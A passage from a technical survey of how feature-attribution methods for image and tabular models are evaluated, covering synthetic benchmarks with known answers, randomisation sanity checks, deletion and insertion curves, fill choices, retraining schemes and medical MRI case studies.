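The "exact Shapley" column is the correlation between a method's attributions and the Shapley values computed from the known distribution. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the change in output when each feature alone becomes unknown. Monotonicity measures whether the effects of features, added one by one, follow the order of their attributions. The retraining score comes from removing features and retraining the model.

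Knowing the distribution makes these numbers more accurate, but the metrics still disagree. L2X does no better than random numbers on the first two metrics, yet it comes second on infidelity. Monotonicity hardly separates any method from random numbers, since all its values lie between 0.517 and 0.562 and vary by about 0.02 between trials. SHAPR's 0.930 shows that it estimates one kind of Shapley value well, as its designers intended, but does not show whether that value is the right explanation.

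The library also lets evaluators vary one property of the data at a time. When the labels were a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, most methods scored above 0.9 on faithfulness. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated.

For regression, Liu and colleagues created an artificial version of a wine-quality dataset with 11 continuous features. They drew the features from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the real data, and labelled each artificial wine with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to real wines. When the methods explained a decision tree trained on the artificial wines, SHAPR again came closest to the exact Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945. But its retraining score was 0.549, below the 0.698 for random numbers. On artificial forest-fire data, where the target is the area burned, MAPLE scored 0.804 against the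 exact Shapley values but 0.080 on faithfulness.

Computing the averages exactly also does not settle whether an attribution should describe the model or the data. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁, which has a correlation of 0.5 with another feature, *x*₂. If *x*₂ = 2, learning its value first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, while learning it after *x*₁ changes nothing. The Shapley value of *x*₂ is the average of these two effects, 0.5, although the model ignores *x*₂. If the evaluator instead draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, the value is 0. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for explanations that should be "true to the model", such as the reasons for refusing a loan, and the version with correlations for explanations that should be "true to the data".

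### A feature that matters only to the model

Suppressor variables, which the previous section introduced, show that neither version satisfies everyone. Suppose a model predicts the weight *z* of a lorry's cargo from the weight of the loaded lorry, *x*₁ = *z* + *d*, and the weight of the empty lorry, *x*₂ = *d*, where *d* is independent of *z*. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers the cargo's weight exactly, yet *x*₂ alone carries no information about *z*.

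Suppose cargoes and empty lorries both average 10 tonnes, with the same spread. One lorry weighs 12 tonnes empty and 23 tonnes loaded, so the model predicts a cargo of 11 tonnes, 1 above the average. SHAP with independent draws attributes +3 tonnes to the loaded weight and −2 tonnes to the empty weight, relative to the average lorry.

The empty weight's score of −2 correctly describes the model, because replacing the empty weight of 12 with the average of 10 raises the prediction from 11 to 13. The score is wrong under Haufe and colleagues' condition, which requires it to be zero here.

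Accounting for correlations brings the empty weight's attribution closer to zero, but not to zero. Suppose both weights are normally distributed. Learning the empty weight first gives no information about the cargo. Someone who first learns that the loaded weight is 3 tonnes above average expects the cargo to be 1.5 tonnes above average, and learning the empty weight then lowers this to 1 tonne. The Shapley value of the empty weight is the average of these two changes, 0 and −0.5, which is −0.25.

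The "known answer" in a synthetic benchmark therefore depends on how its designers define relevance. If they count only features associated with the target, a correct description of this model will lose points.

### A network with hand-set weights

A trained model may also not use the features that researchers planted in the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *AttributionLab* with a training set of two images. One contains a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other contains two circles in similar positions. A network learned to tell the images apart perfectly. It still classified both correctly when shown only the edge shapes, but its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, when shown only the central shapes. An attribution to the central shape would have matched the design of the data but misdescribed the network. Two images are too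 few to show how often this happens, but the result shows that perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a model uses the planted features.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by explaining a model whose workings they can read directly. The OpenXAI benchmark, for instance, compares attributions with the coefficients of a linear model. Zhang and colleagues instead build a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and choose every weight themselves. The network finds the most common colour in an image:

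1. Each image has a dark grey background and four patches, each with its own colour. About half the pixels in a patch have that colour, and the rest match the background.
2. The early layers compare each pixel with each target colour and output 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
3. The later layers add up the matches. The total for each colour is its logit, and the network predicts the colour with the highest total.

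The exact match in step 2 uses only ordinary parts of a neural network. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers, ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1) is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. The result for *i* = *N* − 1 minus the result for *i* = *N* is therefore 1 only when *x* equals *N*. The network applies this test to a pixel's red, green and blue values, and another unit outputs 1 only if all three match.

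Other units respond to any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and feed into the totals through random connections. They imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data.

Zhang and colleagues set the correct attribution at +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other colours, and 0 for the background. It is certain which pixels the network uses, but the equal values of −1 are a simplifying choice. For example, if three colours have totals of 3, 2 and 0, the winner's probability is 0.71. Adding one pixel of the runner-up lowers it to 0.49, but adding one pixel of the last colour instead lowers it only to 0.67. If the score is the winner's logit rather than its probability, pixels of the other colours have no effect.

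Each attribution gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the relevant pixels' importance that the attribution captures). A method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5.

| Method | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for networks | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative contributions scored separately | Fail |
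| LIME | Image divided by the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| LIME | Image divided by Quickshift | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by SAM, a large segmentation model | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients; occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients; occlusion | True background as baseline | Pass |
| GradCAM; IBA; ExPerturb | Positive contributions only, smoothed answer | Pass |

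GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb produce smooth heatmaps of the regions that favour a class. GradCAM combines a late layer's activations using gradients as weights. IBA restricts the information passing through a hidden layer, and ExPerturb searches for a mask over the image.

The true background has a value of 20 in each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 255, so it is hard to distinguish from black by eye. But black is an unfamiliar colour for the network, so a black baseline activates its unpredictable units. The evaluator knows the right baseline here, which nobody does for a trained network.

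The choice of correct answer also affects the ranking. IBA came second of eight methods when only positive contributions counted, and last in a second experiment that counted all relevant pixels. The network in the second experiment had different weights from the first network but gave the same outputs on ordinary images.

A variant with a numeric output counts the white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after dividing that count by 30. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, identified nearly all the white pixels and little else. The usual black baseline is correct for this task because the background is black.

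Zhang and colleagues also tested metrics that replace pixels and measure the network's response. In the counting variant, these metrics ranked the methods in almost the same order as a ranking based on the known answer, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 1. In the colour task, where the replacement pixels were again black, the correlation for one of the metrics, insertion, was only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues report that it rises to 0.42 without the response to unfamiliar colours. But they calculated that figure with a different version of the correct answer, and according to their appendix, the units causing the response were still in the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those units.

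### Explanatory inversion

Some experiments with trained models assume the opposite, that a model ignores a feature it had no reason to learn. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this design to look for what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation follows from the model's output instead of showing how the inputs produced it.

Their regression data have six features, and the target is *x*₁ · sin(*x*₁) · log(1 + |*x*₂|) plus noise. The other four features are irrelevant during training. In the altered test set, one of these four becomes 0.8 times the target plus noise. Their image task is to distinguish circles from squares, and the altered test set has a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every square. They say a good method should give no importance to the altered feature or the added pixel.

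The inversion score is √((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²)/2). *F* measures how well attributions match the effect of masking each feature, and *R* is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature's value changes. The score runs from 0 to 100%, and lower is better.

| Method | Regression network, before and after | Image network, before and after |
|---|---|---|
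| SHAP | 25.7, 42.3 | 46.4, 62.8 |
| LIME | 26.8, 43.6 | 53.8, 62.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 27.6, 44.7 | 44.0, 54.4 |
| Occlusion | 26.5, 42.8 | 45.6, 58.4 |

The occlusion results undermine Tan and colleagues' conclusion that all these methods are prone to inversion. Occlusion calculates attributions from differences between the model's outputs. If the regression network ignored the altered feature, its outputs would be the same in both test sets, and so would occlusion's attributions and inversion score. But the score rose by 16.3 points. Unless the test sets differed in some other way, the network must have responded to the altered feature, so an attribution to that feature would be correct. The same is likely true for the images, because a convolutional network applies its filters everywhere, including the corner with the bright pixel.

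The score is also hard to interpret. A faithful attribution should often change when the output changes, yet the formula penalizes a high *R*. The formula also contradicts the paper's written definition of *R*, in which a high value is a good sign.

Tan and colleagues propose a correction that moves each feature slightly, measures how much its attribution varies, and shrinks the unstable attributions. The correction reduced the rise in the inversion score by 1.8 percentage points on average across their tabular, image and text tasks. For random forests, however, the rise increased from 14.2 to 14.6 points with SHAP and from 17.5 to 19.7 points with LIME.

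### Randomising the weights or the labels

Randomisation tests don't require a list of relevant features. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that a heatmap can't help debug a network if it stays the same when the network loses everything it has learned. In their main test, they compute heatmaps for a trained network, then replace its weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, and recompute the heatmaps after each step until no trained weights remain. The networks they tested included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

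In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its heatmaps did not change even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which convincingly outlines the object in a photograph without using any model.

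The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions before and after randomisation was still high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. A black baseline therefore gives the background of an MNIST digit zero attribution, which is correct for any network.

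The label test has a similar weakness. A network that has memorised random labels still has to tell the digits apart by their strokes, so its heatmaps will probably look somewhat like those of a network trained on the true labels.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. They prove that pure noise does very well on such a ranking. A common similarity measure, SSIM, includes the factor

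(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*),

where *σ*ₐᵦ is the covariance of two heatmaps within a patch, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, which brings the factor close to zero if *C* is small. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because those layers can't respond to a pixel that the intact lower layers don't respond to. When they randomised the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, they found that plain areas such as a lake's surface remained irrelevant. This argument applies only to partial randomisation, so it doesn't justify the lack of change in Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps once no trained layers remained.

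Yet Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and Integrated Gradients when they replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy and measured how well the attributions matched the change in the score. Such tests also have problems, so these conflicting results don't show which ranking is right.

Other work has found that the original findings apply less broadly. Binder and colleagues cite studies in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task and the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods tested, all those that leave the gradient computation unmodified react to random weights.

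The tests remain in use, sometimes to support conclusions they can't justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after randomisation as evidence that its highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random noise would also give low similarity. The test can expose a method that ignores the model's weights, but passing it rules out only that fault.

### Whether the results carry over to trained models

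A method that finds the coloured pixels when tested on a hand-built network may still give wrong explanations of a network trained on photographs. Zhang and colleagues accept this and use their test only to reject methods. If a method's developers claim that it works for all convolutional networks, one failure refutes the claim.

A method's failure on a constructed network may matter little in practice if that network is unusual. The colour detector does not respond to a shade that differs from its target by a single unit in one channel. Trained networks rarely distinguish shades so sharply, so a method that does poorly on this detector might do better on them.

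Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the same behaviour in VGG16 trained on ImageNet. DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and Integrated Gradients highlighted different objects when the baseline changed. LIME's heatmaps were less noisy with SAM than with the other segmentation algorithms on both VGG16 and a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

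These comparisons are visual and unscored because nobody knows which pixels VGG16 uses. They are good evidence that Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline in real networks too, since the heatmaps visibly change with the baseline and seeing this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The evidence about DeepSHAP is weaker, because neighbouring pixels might really have opposite effects in a trained network. For LIME, Zhang and colleagues note that the heatmaps with SAM agree better with human perception, but this only shows that they look plausible to people. SAM is good at outlining objects, so it would produce tidy heatmaps even for a network that relied on the background.

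For tabular data, Liu and colleagues trained models on the real wines and on the artificial wines, then compared the two sets of explanations for the same real test wines. The two sets differed little for each of three types of model. This suggests that the artificial data lead to explanations similar to those from the real data, though both sets could share the same error.

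## Removing parts of an image and measuring the prediction

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network trained on photographs uses, so evaluators need a test that doesn't require a known answer. The most common one removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the network's score falls. If the heatmap correctly identifies the pixels that matter, the score should fall quickly. The baseline value that replaces the removed pixels, here called the fill, can change which heatmap does best on this test.

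### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its usual form. They objected to judging heatmaps against boxes that people had drawn around objects, since a network may rely on the background. Their deletion procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Replace a fixed number of pixels with a constant value, starting with those that the heatmap ranks highest.
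3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early. For insertion, the evaluator starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better.

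Insertion starts from a blurred canvas, which produces fewer sharp edges than a plain one. On a plain canvas, the shape of the restored region can itself suggest an object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region that the network classifies as a balloon. Deletion uses a plain fill because blurring a small region removes too little. A good network can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

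RISE is also an explanation method that runs the network on thousands of copies of the image, each with random regions darkened. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the copies that leave it visible. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for GradCAM. The deletion test suits RISE because RISE builds its heatmaps by darkening pixels in much the same way.

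*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop early, using only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so stopping early may change the scores less than expected.

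The same paper prefers deletion to insertion, and so does *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The early steps of deletion test the network on images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it. Insertion also favours spread-out heatmaps, because they add secondary evidence to the blank image sooner. These arguments are reasonable, although both papers introduce methods that do worse than RISE on insertion.

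### Two heatmaps and two fills

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "goldfish", and the evaluator divides the photograph into four equal patches: the body, the tail, the head and the water. Method A ranks them in that order. Method B ranks the head first, then the body, the water and the tail. The table shows the probability as the evaluator removes the patches one by one.

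| Fill | Method | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Black | B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Blur | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Blur | B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is 0.25 times the sum of the average probabilities for each pair of neighbouring columns. For method A with black fill, this is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.35.

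Method A scores better when the removed pixels are filled with black, and method B scores better when they are blurred, although the network, photograph and heatmaps are the same in both tests. The network might rely on the orange of the body and the detail of the eye. Black fill removes the colour, but a black patch over the head still looks a little like a dark eye. Blurring keeps the colour but destroys the eye. Both results would then be correct, but they measure the effects of removing different kinds of information.

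### Removing regions

*IROF* (iterative removal of features; Rieger and Hansen, 2020) removes whole regions instead of single pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. An algorithm divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. The evaluator replaces the segments with the mean colour of the dataset, in order of their average heatmap value, and divides the predicted probability after each removal by the original one. The score is the area above the curve of these ratios, so higher is better. In the goldfish example with black fill, method A would score 1 − 0.35/0.9 = 0.61 and method B 0.53.

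Deletion and IROF can disagree. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that a method may do well on deletion by finding a few pixels with a very strong effect, yet fail to identify the most important regions.

Rieger and Hansen tested whether IROF could distinguish gradient heatmaps from random rankings on 40 images. It could when the removed regions were filled with the mean colour (*p* = 0.000004), but not when they were filled with black (*p* = 0.12), although they write that all the *p*-values were below 0.05. The choice of fill therefore still matters when regions are removed.

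They also included an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. On a network that classifies skin diseases, it scored 30.3, above Integrated Gradients at 29.2 and plain gradients at 25.7. Either these two methods explain that network poorly, or the edges in the photographs happen to coincide with what the network uses. The IROF scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Images unlike the training data

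Part of the fall in probability may come from the fill itself, because the model was not trained on patched images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in this way, accuracy was 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the original fall came from the images looking unfamiliar to the model.

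#### Retraining after removal

In ROAR (remove and retrain), the evaluator uses each explanation method to compute heatmaps for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains five new networks from scratch at each level. Accuracy on the altered test images falls faster when the explanation method is better. On three image datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

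The test requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that applying it to the methods in their comparison would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to a particular model. Suppose that two pixels are always identical and the original network uses only the first. A correct heatmap ranks that pixel first. If that pixel is removed, a retrained network learns from the other one, so accuracy stays the same and the heatmap gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal.

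Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, post-processed heatmaps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improved. Blurrier masks tended to score better on three image datasets, probably because a blurry heatmap removes whole areas, while a sharper one leaves scattered pixels from which a new network can reconstruct the rest. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that a heatmap contains more information about the model.

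#### A less detectable fill

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes ROAD (remove and debias), which avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, so the gap is hard to detect. With this fill, eight attribution methods ranked very similarly with and without retraining. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

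This result justifies skipping the retraining, but it doesn't show that either ranking is correct. Song and colleagues saw the same association with blurriness in ROAD. The fill also preserves any information about a missing pixel that its neighbours contain. ROAD therefore measures how much the prediction depends on detail that can't be inferred from the surrounding pixels, and the prediction might hardly change if the network mainly uses broad areas of colour.

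#### Fine-tuning on masked images

F-Fidelity is a compromise between these approaches. The evaluator fine-tunes the trained network on images with random gaps, then removes only a random part of the highly ranked pixels, so that the test images resemble those used in fine-tuning. The gaps in fine-tuning don't depend on any heatmap, so the same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every explanation method. F-Fidelity takes far less computation than ROAR but more than ROAD, and the evaluator needs access to the network's weights and suitable training images.

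F-Fidelity measures how important the pixels are to a fine-tuned version of the network that the heatmaps explain. Fine-tuning on images with gaps teaches a network to use several sources of evidence, in case one is missing. If the original relied on the eye alone and the fine-tuned version also uses the fins, removing the eye will affect the fine-tuned version less. For a bank or hospital that has deployed the original, the fine-tuned version may be the wrong network to test.

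### How much the fill matters in practice

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) repeated the deletion and insertion tests with up to 11 fills, including black, the mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They used about 14,000 explanations for ResNet50 and 6,000 for a vision transformer. On both networks, the methods' deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill to another.

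The insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's hidden activations. On average, 80% of the insertion area came from steps in which the image was out of distribution, while most of the deletion area came from images that were still fairly familiar. They conclude that insertion mainly gives high scores to heatmaps that quickly make the image familiar to the network again, whatever the fill, which explains the stable rankings. This supports the earlier preference for deletion, although deletion rankings depend more on the fill.

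Picard and colleagues also argue that the best ranking of features depends on how they are removed even in linear models. If removing a feature sets it to zero, removing feature *i* lowers the score by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, its weight times its value, and the best ranking follows these products. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all give that ranking. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they claim that the best ranking follows the weights alone, as the plain gradient does.

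The second proof contains a sign error. With weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 6, the score is 9. The noise adds 0.5 to a feature on average, so changing the feature with the larger weight first raises the score to 10.5, while changing the other first raises it only to 9.5. The gradient ranks the feature with the larger weight first, so its ranking has the larger deletion area and is the worse of the two. It would be the better one if the noise lowered the features. The general conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on the fill.

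A good fill should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network. None of the standard fills did both, and those that removed more information generally made the images less familiar. With some fills, ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence even when the image contained nothing else.

Picard and colleagues considered filling the removed region with a generative model, but this can put the evidence back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator used to replace the snow will probably produce more snow. They instead searched for an image that makes the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and used it as the fill. This gave a better trade-off between the two aims than the other fills. However, the fill differs for each network, which complicates comparisons between them. A better trade-off also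 doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct.

### A breast MRI classifier

The choice of fill can also determine whether a test detects any difference between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and compared seven explanation methods with a random ranking.

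A transformer divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch's computation uses the others. The network can therefore leave patches out of its computation instead of filling them with replacement values, which is called attention masking. The table gives deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM, and Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients.

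| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, every method scores within about 0.01 of the random ranking, while with attention masking the same heatmaps beat it by 0.095 to 0.176. "Black" here is ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans, so the network probably reacts to the strange patches regardless of their position. An evaluator who used only black fill might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

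Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the two best methods swap ranks between fills. This is weaker evidence, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap under every fill. Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled form of removal, but it works only for transformers, and a transformer that has never processed images with missing patches may still respond to them in unexpected ways.

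The study also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair. GradCAM produces a different heatmap for each class, while methods that use attention weights alone produce one heatmap for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's heatmaps over the classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 and 0.413 of the two attention-only methods. GradCAM's lead over them therefore depended on knowing which class to explain.

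The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking of the methods may be different for a better one.

### Overlap with a lesion

Doctors may care more about whether a heatmap highlights the tumour than about its deletion curve. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined whether heatmaps that locate tumours well also do well on deletion curves. They used 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists, and trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of tumour.

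One set of networks had ordinary training, while the other had an additional objective that rewarded the network when the GradCAM heatmap of a flipped or cropped image matched the original image's heatmap after the same flip or crop. Neither set was trained on the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Additional objective |
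|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's highest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap with the tumour improved on both measures. Insertion also improved, but deletion got worse and IROF didn't change. The results for single tumour types were just as mixed. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

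The areas are harder to interpret because the two columns describe different networks as well as different heatmaps. A network that stays more confident when parts of an image are missing will have larger insertion and deletion areas even if its heatmaps are no better. Both areas rose by 0.05, so the difference between them was 0.37 with both kinds of training. We would expect this result if the additional objective made the networks more confident on incomplete images but did not change how faithful the heatmaps were.

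The study used only one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed. The changes in the insertion and deletion areas are also smaller than their standard deviations across the five divisions, which were 0.06 to 0.07. A small gain or loss in faithfulness therefore remains possible, but the study gives no reason to infer a gain from the better overlap.

Keeping the two apart also matters on these images because earlier research found that the tumour type can be predicted from areas outside the tumour, partly due to how the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary networks were right 95% of the time, but the heatmap's highest point lay in the tumour only 7% of the time. If the networks were using areas outside the tumour, moving the heatmaps onto it would have made the heatmaps less faithful.

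### Training a network to maximise the areas

Deletion and insertion areas have become standard enough that researchers now build methods to optimise them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network, the masking network, to produce heatmaps for a model whose weights stay fixed. They call the method Ra-NEM. Each training step works as follows:

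1. The masking network reads the model's hidden activations for an image and gives every pixel a number.
2. The algorithm picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise.
3. The model computes the probability of its original prediction for the altered image.
4. The algorithm adjusts the masking network to raise this probability.

Choosing the top *k* pixels has no useful derivative, so step 4 uses a smooth approximation. Because *k* varies over the whole range, the average probability in step 3 estimates the insertion area.

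Møller and colleagues say that the same training also optimises the deletion area, because the two areas add up to 1 when the fill is the same. This is true of the deletion curve in their formula, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but not of the usual deletion test. The function *s* = 0.6 × max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.3 × *x*₃ from the section on theory shows the difference, with an input of (1, 1, 1) and a fill of zero. Since *x*₁ and *x*₂ are interchangeable, these three rankings cover every case.

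| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Usual deletion area (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The best ranking for insertion is the worst for deletion. It places *x*₂ late because *x*₂ adds nothing once *x*₁ is present, but during deletion the score stays high until *x*₂ is removed. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas, a popular summary, is the same for all these rankings. Picard and colleagues found that rankings based on this difference also depend on the fill.

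Møller and colleagues use that difference as their main measure, with blur for insertion and black for deletion. They trained the masking networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. The table compares Ra-NEM with two of the eight other methods.

| Model | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
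| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three models and fifth on VGG16. Once trained, it takes an average of 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

To check the effect of the fill, Møller and colleagues recomputed the results for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, with noise, black or blur for both curves. Ra-NEM stayed first, followed by RISE and Integrated Gradients, and the researchers describe the ranking as stable. But in their main comparison, which mixes two fills, Integrated Gradients ranks above RISE on the same model. Ra-NEM was also trained with noise, black and blur fills, so the check doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar fill.

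#### What a high score still shows

A method's score can still be accurate when the method optimises the metric. If Ra-NEM has a large insertion area, the model keeps its prediction when only the top-ranked pixels remain on these canvases. A user who wants to know exactly that has good reason to choose the method with the highest score. A high score is weaker evidence for anything broader, such as which parts of an unaltered photograph the model relies on, because the masking network may have learned to exploit quirks of the test.

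One possible quirk is the balloon effect that Petsiuk and colleagues described. For a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the model doesn't need most of the head. But the pixels along the outline also form the shape of a hammer on the empty canvas. An evaluator could test whether this shape matters by keeping the same pixel positions and filling them with colours from an unrelated photograph. If the model still predicted "hammer", the shape of the mask would be contributing to the prediction, and the heatmap would be attributing that contribution to the pixels.

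Tests that were not used in training are more informative. Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to black out before the prediction changed. For ResNet50, they had to black out 17% with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE. Training never rewarded Ra-NEM for changing a prediction, so this is evidence that its rankings are useful beyond its training objective, although black was again the fill used in training.

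Ra-NEM also passed the randomisation test from the previous section, since its heatmaps changed when the model's weights were random. This doesn't rule out that the masking network merely learned to outline objects, though Møller and colleagues conclude that it does. The masking network takes the model's activations as input, and random weights scramble them, so the heatmaps would change even if the network had learned only to find objects in those activations. Infidelity can't serve as an independent check either, because Ra-NEM's values give only a ranking and don't predict how much the score changes.

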